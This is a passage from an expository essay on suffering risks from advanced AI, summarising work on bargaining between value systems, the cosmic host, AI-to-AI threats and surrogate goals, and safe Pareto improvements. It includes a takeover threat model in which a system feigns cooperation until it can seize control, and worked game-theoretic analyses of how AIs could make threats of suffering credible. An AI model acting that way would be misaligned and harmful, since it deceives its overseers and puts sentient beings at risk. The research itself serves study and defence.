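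An agreement made in advance also works like insurance. Somebody who wants a single immortal copy of herself gains almost nothing from owning a second galaxy, so she would exchange a small chance of controlling everything for a near-certainty of one copy. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks that human values are mostly like this, since people would much rather have one galaxy for sure than a 1% chance of a hundred. A strict maximiser is indifferent between the two and doesn't need insurance, but it might still trade if it and its rival valued resources differently. In one of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximiser wants planets for their iron, while its rivals want stars to power happy simulations, so they can swap.

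Some systems would refuse to compromise, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. He describes one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting all matter to a guarantee of half.

The deal also depends on uncertainty about who will win, which an AI maximiser never had if it was already far ahead of everyone when it first became able to bargain. Its builders did have that uncertainty, so two groups in a race could agree on how the winner's machine should treat the loser's values. The machine would keep the agreement only if its builders had given it a goal that required it to.

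### Why good bargains fail

If compromise benefits both sides so much, it ought to be more common. Tomasik describes Toby Ord's 2008 proposal that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate each cancel an equal amount of campaigning and give the money to something both approve of, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this.

He suggests several explanations. Each side may be overconfident about its own effectiveness, or pretend to be. Donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy. The two sides' work may also not cancel out exactly. People can also become less willing to give up a sacred value when offered money for it, although they sometimes trade one sacred value for another.

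An AI might have no sacred values and no wish to impress anyone, but it could still be overconfident. In the worked bargain, if A has an 80% chance of winning but believes it has a 95% chance, it will refuse a deal that would benefit it. Weighted by the true odds, A gains 4 units from the deal if it loses and gives up 1.6 if it wins. Tomasik cites James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting, with terms that reflect each side's chance of victory. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents would settle their factual disagreements, though each would still have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength.

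The terms would not be fair in the ordinary sense either. Tomasik accepts that what a group gets from a bargain depends on its power, so a group with little power gets little, and the minds that would suffer in A's factories get nothing unless someone with power bargains on their behalf.

### Repeated dealings

Two parties who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate even without a contract. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual cheating, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. After each round, another follows with probability w. If the victim of a cheat never cooperates again, cheating yields an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w) and steady cooperation yields 3/(1 − w), so cooperation is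 better whenever w is above 1/2.

Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the most successful strategies never cheated first but retaliated when the other side did. He concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should offer cooperation first and withdraw it for a while if the other side doesn't reciprocate. He says many smaller, repeated choices lead up to the final race for advanced AI, even though the race itself may be a one-off dilemma.

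This gives a system that is gaining power a reason to cooperate only while it still needs its partners. A system that plans to take over expects the interaction to end, so for that system w falls towards zero as the takeover approaches. The model predicts that such a system would behave well for years before that point, so its good behaviour would not show that it will keep cooperating.

After space is colonized, distance would make repeated dealings slow. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. The most distant delegates would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. Ignoring the expansion of space, a trillion years would still allow about 10,000 rounds. Checking compliance would be harder, since colonists who broke the rules could also destroy the inspectors. He therefore thinks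 it would be easiest to divide up the universe before the first probes leave, either by assigning regions or by having every probe carry the same compromise. That would require machines whose goals stay fixed for billions of years while they keep learning, which he considers very hard to achieve.

### How far could trade go?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers trade on the largest scale. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, and ask how humanity might reach one. It could do so if most people came to hold the right moral view and acted on it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this will happen. People agree today about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, people with different views could each pursue their own ideal,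 and these ideals would look less and less alike.

They also consider whether superintelligent advisers would lead people to agree. Such advice could correct errors of fact and logic, but people who start from different values could reflect without error and still disagree. A moral truth, if there is one, may seem too strange for most people to act on, and without one it is unclear why everyone would arrive at the same values.

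Wealth would not necessarily make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that yields $800 billion a year, of which they give away roughly $50 billion, or 6%. People whose selfish wants are satisfied might help others, but they might equally want a thousand more copies of themselves or more galaxies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between a minority who care about doing good and everyone else. If most people wanted a comfortable, familiar utopia and a few were utilitarians who wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The same resources can also serve different views. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. And if most people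 cared little about digital minds, a minority who cared a lot could pay them to treat those minds well, provided it was cheap.

Trade works least well between views that always want more. If two such views each need all matter arranged in their own particular way, a compromise will gain little over each using its own share. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. It then matters how much the better view controls at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, perhaps one in a hundred of those with limitless wants does. Threats could also destroy much of what trade achieves. MacAskill once thought that the future, given survival, would on average have less than 1% of its potential value. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5–10%.

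Their standard is much more demanding than the absence of mass suffering, since a future could fall far short of the best possible one without anybody being in agony. Suffering that arises as a by-product also looks like a favourable case for trade, because paperclips made by painless workers would almost fully satisfy both a paperclip maximiser and a suffering-minimiser. No outcome would do the same for a hedonium maximiser and a paperclip maximiser, because the same atoms can't be both hedonium and paperclips.

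Trade can't overcome a lack of partners. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a related reason to spread power widely. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may want it too little to pay for it alone, but all would gain by paying together.

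Suppose that 1,000 owners control equal territories, and each values a unit spent on preventing suffering anywhere at one hundredth of a unit spent on itself. None would spend anything alone. If all agreed to spend one unit each, every owner would lose 1 and gain 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If a single owner with the same values held all 1,000 territories, it would spend nothing, because there would be nobody else to contribute.

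### Similar agents elsewhere

Some writers think that even a lone system could cooperate with agents in parts of the universe it will never reach. Caspar Oesterheld set out this idea in 2017 and called it "multiverse-wide superrationality". It starts from a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The copy will reason the same way and reach the same decision, so either both cooperate or both cheat, and both do better if they cooperate.

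Cooperating can be better even if the other party isn't an exact copy. Let q be the probability that the other party makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q, and cheating has an expected payoff of q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

In a large enough universe, cooperation could be worthwhile even if the correlation with any one agent were much weaker. Suppose that by choosing the gentle plan, A gives up 2 units of value and makes each of 1,000 distant systems one percentage point more likely to do something worth 1 unit to A. The expected gain is 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10 units, so A should choose the gentle plan. Unlike parties to an ordinary trade, these systems don't negotiate and can't observe whether the others did their part.

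A system will reason this way only if it treats its own choice as evidence about what distant systems do. Many decision theorists reject this and would advise A to use the fast plan, because its choice has no effect on those systems. A's goal must also cover distant places. A system that wants only to raise its own reward signal gains nothing if someone in another galaxy makes paperclips, or even raises other systems' rewards.

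*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online essay from early 2026 about the possible norms of advanced civilisations, adds that the argument supports cooperation only in proportion to how similar the agents are. Radically different civilisations may have different decision theories, and the correlation between them could be too weak to matter.

Even a system that accepts the argument has to work out what the other cooperators want. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* discusses a simple rule of helping their values when this requires little sacrifice and not harming them for a small gain. It describes the rule as easy to follow and unlikely to go wrong, but also as vague and likely to fall well short of the largest gains available. A's gentle plan fits the rule if enough of the cooperators dislike suffering. If most of them are various kinds of paperclip maximisers,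 the rule gives A little reason to spare its workers.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom considers whether a machine without rivals on Earth might still be far from the most powerful agent in existence. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the scale of the cosmos. The host could be advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. For example, the universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

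The host may have norms, as clubs and countries do, and it may care about what happens in regions it doesn't control. Bostrom gives a prudential reason to respect these norms, which is that the host could affect one's interests, now or later. He also gives a moral reason, comparing humanity to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. Even if the passenger is strong enough to close it anyway, he has some reason not to.

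Only the prudential reason would motivate an indifferent system, and Bostrom says that compliance for moral reasons may require moral motivation. In the worked example, suppose A assigns probability e to a host watching who would take everything from anyone who caused needless suffering. The fast plan is then worth 100(1 − e), so the gentle plan is better if e is above 2%. Even a system certain that it would defeat everyone on Earth could accept this argument.

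But A would have to know what the host wanted. A different host might punish delay or waste, and if both hosts were equally likely, their effects on A's decision would cancel out. Bostrom allows that a host might consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. He says that if such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, they may prefer our machines to go wrong in the same way. That preference would not protect a worker that can suffer.

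*What can we say about the cosmic host* lays out the assumptions behind the argument. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Each assumption depends on the ones before it. The essay also describes civilisations that would not fit these assumptions because they hide, lie dormant until the universe cools, or don't care what happens elsewhere. It mentions a ban on making an AI suffer only as one example of what the norms could contain.

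The cosmic host is therefore a reason for caution that a very careful system might take seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting that any particular system would be kind to its workers.

### A very small favour

An uncontrolled system might spare others because doing so would require few resources. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a machine that enclosed the sun in solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy. Researchers disagree about whether it would. Paul Christiano has been among the more hopeful, while Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect such a machine to leave nobody alive.

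The hopeful view, that a powerful system would leave humans the sunlight they need, requires the system to care about them only slightly. If training left it with a regard for humans that made up even one part in a million of everything it cares about, sparing them would be worth far more to it than the sunlight. A system with no regard for humans would keep the sunlight, however little it would lose by giving it up, unless it got something in return.

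Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AIs would have that slight regard. According to *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024), Yudkowsky thinks niceness is a contingent trait of humans, or at most of evolved creatures, and doesn't expect it to arise in AIs by default "in any way we'd like". That qualification matters because a system could care slightly about something close to human welfare and satisfy that concern in a way no human would choose. Neither side can test its view on a system powerful enough to make the choice.

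Whoever is right, sparing humans would not by itself prevent by-product suffering, because eight billion people could live comfortably on Earth while the machine's workers suffered everywhere else. If painless workers need an extra 2% of the sun's output, using them would take over forty million times as much energy as leaving the Earth its sunlight. A machine could easily have enough regard for humans to spare them but not enough to switch to painless workers, unless it also gave weight to what those humans thought about the workers' suffering.

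### Being nicer than Clippy

Carlsmith tries to say what regard for other value systems consists of. He argues that humans differ from a paperclip maximiser in more than preferring happiness or fun to paperclips. He takes an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow aliens with something like factory farms. A nice person would not slaughter the aliens to escape. Carlsmith's explanation is that the aliens don't want to die, and a nice agent treats that as a reason in itself, even if it dislikes nearly everything else about them.

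The ethic he has in mind is closer to political liberalism than to giving every preference equal weight. People with different values respect one another's boundaries, deal with each other by consent, and help each other when doing so takes little sacrifice. A view that tried only to satisfy as many preferences as possible would have to serve sadists and paperclip maximisers too.

Carlsmith imagines a group of honest, kind and law-abiding humans who like paperclips and fill their garages with boxes of them. A liberal has no more reason to interfere with them than with people who collect stamps. Carlsmith then supposes that the group prospers by fair means until it controls most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a large and secure territory, but most galaxies become paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is quite different from being killed and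 robbed and doesn't justify the same violent response.

A pure happiness maximiser fails this test, as Clippy does, because it would replace the stamp collector with happier beings. The test is about how an agent treats others, so giving the agent a better goal doesn't help it pass.

Respect for boundaries could also protect cruelty, as in Gloor's scenario of private galaxies without rules. Carlsmith rejects such unlimited freedom. He says that parents may not torture their children behind closed blinds and that the owner of a computer may not abuse digital minds on it. In his view, preventing such harm can justify crossing a boundary, but wanting somebody's land for a better purpose cannot. He admits that drawing these lines requires specifically human values and that he has no settled theory of where to draw them.

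His essay is mostly about how humans should behave and sets aside whether AIs will be nice, but he does mention that niceness lets agents of comparable power live together without wasting resources on conflict. He thinks humans and AIs may be comparably powerful, at least in expectation, during important stages on the way to advanced AI, and that offering AIs with different values a fair stake could give them a reason to work with people. That is an argument for making agreements early, but like the worked bargain, it depends on what the others can offer. If a system cares about others for their own sake, its regard for them doesn't depend on this.

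Even that regard would protect only those the system counted as others. Carlsmith's best guess is that tolerance should depend more on agency and cognitive sophistication than on sentience. By that standard, a simple subroutine that could suffer might have no claim to the decent treatment owed to a virtual scientist. A nice system would spare the subroutine only if it cared about suffering directly, or if someone whose wishes it respected objected on the subroutine's behalf.

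## Could conflict between value systems turn suffering into a threat?

A system that is indifferent to suffering has no reason to torment anyone unless someone powerful wants to prevent it. Suppose system A's only goal is to make paperclips, and system B would give up territory to prevent suffering. A can then threaten to cause suffering unless B gives up territory. B's concern might have protected the workers in A's factories, but it also gives A a reason to create victims solely to use as leverage.

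A could threaten B without understanding suffering, as long as it knew what B most wants to avoid. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned its goals from human preferences. Another AI trying to extort those resources might threaten to violate those preferences in the worst ways, such as by killing people.

### A threat in numbers

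Suppose A demands resources that are worth 10 units to each side. If B refuses, A may use 5 units of its own resources to create suffering that B counts as a loss of 100. Let q be the probability that A carries out the threat after a refusal, and y the probability that B yields.

B loses 10 by yielding and 100q on average by refusing, so yielding is better for B if q is above 10%. The threat is worthwhile for A if

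10y > 5q(1 − y).

| Chance that A carries out the threat (q) | B's expected loss from refusing | B's better response | Threat pays A if y is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | refuse | 2.4% |
| 20% | 20 | yield | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100 | yield | 33.3% |

In the middle row, A profits from the threat even if it expects B to refuse nine times out of ten.

A has difficulty making B believe in q, because once B has refused, carrying out the threat loses A 5 units and gains it nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes this implausibility as built into threats and lists four ways around it. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. For example, A could deposit 6 units with a third party, who keeps them if A backs down. Backing down would then lose A more than carrying out the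 threat.

B can deter the threat by making it known that it will never yield. If A knows this, y is zero and A would lose 5q on average by making the threat, so A does better not to make it, and B loses nothing. But B's refusal is inherently implausible, just as A's threat is. Once a threat with a q of 20% has arrived, B loses 20 on average by refusing and only 10 by yielding. B therefore also has to commit to refusing, and A has to learn of this before making the threat.

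Some threateners may make the demand despite B's policy of refusal, because they misjudge B or want a reputation for ruthlessness. Let e be the share who do. If q is 20%, refusal loses B an average of 20e per potential threatener. A known policy of yielding loses B 10 per potential threatener, because they would all make the demand. Refusal is therefore better for B if e is below 50%. If threateners always carry out their threats, e has to be below 10% for refusal to be better.

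The potential victims might prefer that B yield. If B yields and A keeps its word, nobody is tormented, whereas if B refuses, A might create the suffering. But B could no longer use the resources it hands over to prevent suffering elsewhere, and A could use them to make further threats.

### The drawback of visible concern

If B didn't care about suffering, A would gain nothing by threatening to cause it. The more B cares, the more A can demand. If q is 20% and B counts the threatened suffering as a loss of 1,000 units, B would give up as much as 200 units to prevent it.

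A civilisation that hates suffering could increase it by giving others a reason to create it as a threat. The civilisation would also use its influence to prevent suffering, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. A firm and well-known policy of refusing to give in to threats would remove much of the incentive without requiring the civilisation to care less about suffering.

However, willingness to pay also makes peaceful bargains possible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The two differ in what A would have done if B had not been there. If workers that suffer are A's cheapest option, B's payment for painless ones is a trade. But if painless workers are cheaper by one unit, A could build workers that suffer just to collect 10 units from B for replacing them.

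B would have to know A's costs to tell these cases apart. Baumann thinks distinguishing threats from beneficial trade is quite difficult, and that teaching machines to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem. A system that refused everything resembling a threat would miss chances to spare A's workers, while one that gave in too readily would attract blackmail.

### Why capable agents might fail to agree

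Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would have. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* sorts the possible explanations for such conflict into two groups. Either the AIs don't find conflict costly, meaning that no available outcome is better for all of them, or they are capable enough to fight but not to avoid fighting. A system that valued revenge for its own sake could belong to the first group. The second is more puzzling, since one would expect very intelligent agents to find a deal.

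One obstacle is private information. Suppose A can't tell which of two kinds of system B is, and considers them equally likely. The first would count the threatened suffering as a loss of 100, the second as a loss of only 20. With q at 20%, both would meet a demand for 3 units. Only the first would meet a demand for 10, but that demand is worth 4.5 to A on average:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 4.5.

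A therefore makes the larger demand, which creates a one-in-ten chance of the suffering. If the second kind of system could prove how little it would lose, A could ask it for 3 units instead. Its claim alone wouldn't be proof, because the first kind would claim the same. Proof might require B to open its code to inspection, which could also show A how to defeat B.

Another obstacle is that A may be unable to promise credibly that it will stop making demands. B would rather give up 10 units once than face an expected loss of 20. But if B expects three such demands, it would lose 30 by yielding to them all, so it does better to refuse the first. Both sides would gain if A could bind itself to ask only once. The problem gets worse if A's power is growing quickly, because A could reopen any settlement next year from a stronger position.

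Binding commitments don't necessarily solve the problem, because agents can make them too early. Suppose two systems each lock their successors into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and neither can check what the other has done until a day later. Each hoped to commit first and leave the other to settle for 40%, but their locked-in demands now add up to 120%.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that programs can fail to coordinate even when they read each other's code. For example, two AI assistants may have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

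Each owner believes that the other has probably sent a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists. The best reply is a program that always insists, so both owners send one and the meeting never takes place. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't prevent this, because the owners have already chosen which programs to send.

Transparency can help or harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that agents that can verify each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive, because rivals will believe them. These agents can also verify cooperative commitments, and two kinds of proposal try to use this ability.

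### Surrogate goals

Baumann's proposal is meant to make threats harmless if they happen. An agent adds a meaningless goal to its real ones, hoping that others will threaten that one instead. In his example, Alice, who wants above all to stay alive, comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

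Suppose B counts such a platinum sphere as a loss of 100, and making one would use up 5 units of A's resources, the same as creating the suffering. B responds to both threats in the same way, except that it is very slightly less willing to yield to threats of suffering, so A prefers to threaten the sphere. In the example with private information, A still expects about 4.5 units and B loses as many resources as before, but the one-in-ten chance of mass suffering becomes a one-in-ten chance of a platinum sphere. A has hardly any reason to resist this change, unlike a policy of refusal.

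The proposal depends on several conditions, which Baumann found surprisingly difficult to specify. A has to believe that B really cares about spheres. Once B does care, it has a reason to hide this, because revealing it invites threats, so B should announce the change before making it. Designers could also build the surrogate goal into an AI from the start, as they could with a fallback goal, and a rival might verify it by simulating the AI.

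The two threats must also stay about equally attractive. If platinum became scarce and a sphere required 7 units, A would go back to threatening suffering. If a sphere required only 1 unit, threatening B would become less risky and probably more common. A could also punish B for a change that made threats less profitable, and the punishment would target what B originally cared about.

Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the further problem that threateners know how much they would lose by carrying out a threat, but their targets don't. Causing suffering might ruin one threatener's reputation and do nothing to another's. In an example where the first would lose 8 units by causing suffering and the second would lose 2, the target could adopt a surrogate goal of preventing a certain sphere from being made. If either threatener would lose 5 units by making the sphere,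 the first can now threaten the target at a smaller loss, while the second continues to threaten suffering.

Suffering is an especially difficult case because many parties may care about it. If ten systems would each make concessions to prevent the same suffering, A can pressure all of them with a single threat that takes 5 units to carry out. If each adopts its own surrogate goal, A would have to make ten different spheres, which would take 50 units, so it would prefer to threaten the suffering. The ten systems could agree on one kind of sphere, but each might then be tempted to choose a less common surrogate that fewer threats would target.

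B also has to keep the new goal. Once it cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann, who attributes this objection to Yudkowsky, suggests that B could commit to making no further changes, but he admits it's unclear how.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. In a typical case, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn $100 of its own money instead. A method succeeds if it makes the model yield to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it would normally yield to the original one.

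In tests based on 101 scenarios, explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did much better, and a three-step procedure did nearly as well as fine-tuning. The first prompt has the model check whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite the scenario as an ordinary threat, and the third requests a response without mentioning surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models.

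The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers instructed them otherwise. The experiment also tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. Securing that belief seems to be the hardest condition to meet.

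### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Such improvements are often hard to recognise in advance. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve first. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares letting Alice and Bob play Chicken with giving each of them $5. Which is better depends on how they would have played. If both expect to win, they may both turn down the money.

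A safe Pareto improvement avoids this difficulty because it leaves everyone at least as well off no matter how they would have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They considered people who delegate a game to representatives, and asked whether joint instructions could guarantee an improvement without estimating how the representatives play. For example, two countries might replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war.

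Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, analyze a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding is always worse for that player than swerving, so nobody expects it. However, it gives the first player 8 and the second 0, which is more in total than the 6 available from the ordinary outcomes, so there is a surplus to share.

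The players agree to a replacement game before they begin. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement converts the two answers into real actions and payments. For instance, if only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and receives 3 from the first.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
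| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the outcomes in the same order and the gaps between them in the same proportions, so a player who would have dared in the original game has the same reason to dare in the replacement. Neither player has to reveal or change their expectations, and both do at least as well as in the original in every row.

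If the crash represents a threat that someone carries out, the replacement makes that outcome less likely but still possible. When both players write "dare", a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve. The chance of a crash must be 5/12 for the average payoff to be −2.

Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, and payments between the players can't produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The players agree always to choose an outcome worth 6 in total, so they never crash. If both write "dare", they pay the outsider 24 and divide the loss so that each ends up with −9, as in a crash. The outsider pays them in advance for this possible income, so they come out slightly ahead in every case.

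The same arrangement could in principle replace mass suffering with a payment, but B would have to lose as much from paying as it would have lost from the suffering. That could be more than B owns, and the model assumes that nobody runs out of money. The arrangement also requires an outsider who has no influence on the players and whom both can trust to pay.

All these schemes work only if the players expect the replacement game to go the same way as the original and can make binding joint commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards, which may be easier than verifying an agent's reasoning beforehand.

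There may also be several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size and found that allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common, but also tended to make choosing among them harder.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program keeps its original strategy but is willing to renegotiate if the result would be wasteful. In the scheduling example, two programs that insist on different slots could move to slot 3, giving each owner 1 instead of nothing. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, agents always prefer to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome. One assumption is that nobody will punish an agent merely for being willing to renegotiate.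 The parties are not guaranteed to get more than that minimum payoff.

### Compared with suffering as a by-product

Suffering can occur as a by-product with only one powerful system, but threats require at least two, one of which objects to the suffering. The threatened suffering occurs only if bargaining fails. A secure singleton would have no other system to extort, while a world with many powerful systems would have more opportunities for threats and also for the trades that could spare A's workers.

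Some of the largest uncertainties about suffering as a by-product, such as how many workers would happen to be conscious, don't apply to suffering used as a threat. A threatener has to convince its target that the victims can suffer, so it would choose whatever kind of mind the target found most convincing. Unless it used living victims, digital minds would still have to be capable of suffering, but it would no longer matter whether painless workers were more efficient.

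Suffering created as a threat could also be far more intense than the suffering of workers, who must still be able to do their jobs. A threatener wants to cause its target the greatest possible loss for the resources it uses. Suppose suffering workers use 1% of a system's resources. If deliberately designed suffering were a thousand times as intense per unit of resources, a threatener could produce the same total suffering with 0.001%.

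On the other hand, a successful threat produces no suffering, and a threatener has no reason to keep harming the victims once the dispute ends, unless it has bound itself to continue, whereas suffering that is a by-product of work lasts as long as the work does. If threateners rarely carried out their threats, even frequent threats could therefore add less expected suffering than an ordinary workforce would. Nobody has a good estimate of how often threats would be carried out.

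The two routes also call for different precautions. Giving A a concern for suffering would improve the treatment of its workers, but if A could be threatened, its rivals could exploit that concern. A surrogate goal could protect B from threats, but it wouldn't help workers that suffer because using them saves A resources, since A would use them even if B didn't exist.

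## Does aligning AI with human values lower the risk?

Most people oppose suffering on a vast scale, so an AI that shared their values should oppose it too. It would look for workers that don't feel pain and run less detailed simulations where it could. It would also have a reason to stop other people or machines from causing suffering across a galaxy. On this argument, alignment reduces suffering risks along with the risk of extinction. But an aligned system would also share people's blind spots, and a nearly aligned system could do harm that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do.

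### What an aligned system could prevent

Sotala and Gloor describe preventing suffering risks as a common interest of people with many different value systems. Utilitarians, libertarians and Christians disagree about what a good future would look like, but hardly any of them want one full of torment. Developers would therefore not have to settle moral philosophy before giving an AI some concern for suffering. Sotala and Gloor also expect some of the ordinary work on making superintelligence safe to reduce these risks.

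Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a broader reason for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They compare what powerful agents will want in the future with what we would want after ideal reflection. The agents' preferences could be parallel to ours (they want what we would want), orthogonal (they care about things we regard as neutral), or antiparallel (they value exactly what we disvalue). They think antiparallel preferences are unlikely to dominate, because there are so many other things to want. Deliberate effort would then mostly produce things that are good or neutral by our standards.

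That is a better argument against deliberate torment than against by-product suffering, since an agent with orthogonal preferences could still do enormous harm while pursuing its goal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but they suggest that even a little concern for "sentient tools" could prevent much of the suffering. Designers of digital workers wouldn't have to make pain as intense as evolution did. A system with human values would presumably have at least that much concern for its workers, if it recognised that they could suffer.

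An aligned system might even reduce suffering that already exists on other planets. David Pearce calls sending probes to help wild animals there "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik is doubtful because nobody has found such animals, any alien life may be mostly bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want to leave it alone. He also thinks settling space would probably increase suffering even if every reachable planet had suffering wildlife, because life on a planet captures so little of its star's energy. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a civilisation that used all the light of a similar star would reduce total suffering only if its computers contained less than a billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the wildlife it had rescued.

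### Whose suffering counts?

An AI that learns its values from people will learn that torturing a neighbour is outrageous but that factory farming is a normal way to produce eggs. If it treats digital minds the way people treat farmed hens, it may cause suffering on an astronomical scale while remaining faithful to human values.

Partial concern for digital minds may not prevent this. Suppose that the suffering of digital workers would cancel 0.5% of a future's value if it counted in full, and that preventing it would lose 0.1%. An AI that gave digital minds a tenth of the weight of humans would count their suffering as a loss of only 0.05%, so it would let the suffering continue. It would prevent the suffering if it gave them more than a fifth of the weight. Few people today have a settled view on what the weight should be, and many would say zero for simple subroutines.

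One response is to give the AI better values than people have now. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a goal based on what people would want under better conditions. LessWrong's entry of the same name describes an AI that predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were the people they hope to be. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes that converge.

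Tomasik finds ideal moral reflection attractive in principle. People could consider every argument that moral philosophers have made, along with many that nobody has thought of. They could even experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions to judge how bad it is. But he doesn't think this process is likely to happen, because those who take over the future may well do so by disregarding everyone else's wishes. Even if it did happen, different people might still find different moral views compelling.

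The standard version extrapolates only the wishes of humans alive today. Animals and digital minds therefore benefit only as far as those humans, once idealised, would care about them. Defenders of this version reply that if animals deserve concern, better-informed humans will recognise it. They also ask what would entitle designers to build an AI that cares more about animals than people do.

A wider, "sentientist" version would include the interests of every being that can suffer or enjoy its life. The case for it starts by comparing a plan to extrapolate only humans' wishes with an AI company's plan to extrapolate only its chief executive's wishes, or only men's. The chief executive might, after long reflection, care equally about everybody, but few people would want to rely on that. Relying on humanity's concern for animals looks riskier still, given how humans have treated animals so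 far.

The wider version raises practical problems. It is hard to say what a hen would want if it knew more and thought faster, because after enough improvement it would no longer be much like a hen. An AI could instead use the hen's present interests, such as avoiding pain, but somebody would have to decide how to compare them with human wishes. Anyone who could easily copy digital minds could also multiply the interests they favoured. Supporters of the wider version concede that such problems could outweigh the moral reasons for preferring it. Under either version, designers can't leave everything to the AI, because they have to choose whose wishes or interests it starts from before it can extrapolate anything.

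### Almost right

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik explains why a small error in an AI's goal (a near miss, or what Sotala and Gloor call "flawed realisation") could be worse than a large one. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a system with nearly human values probably aims to create minds for their own sake, and the minds it creates may be much closer to the ones people sympathise with.

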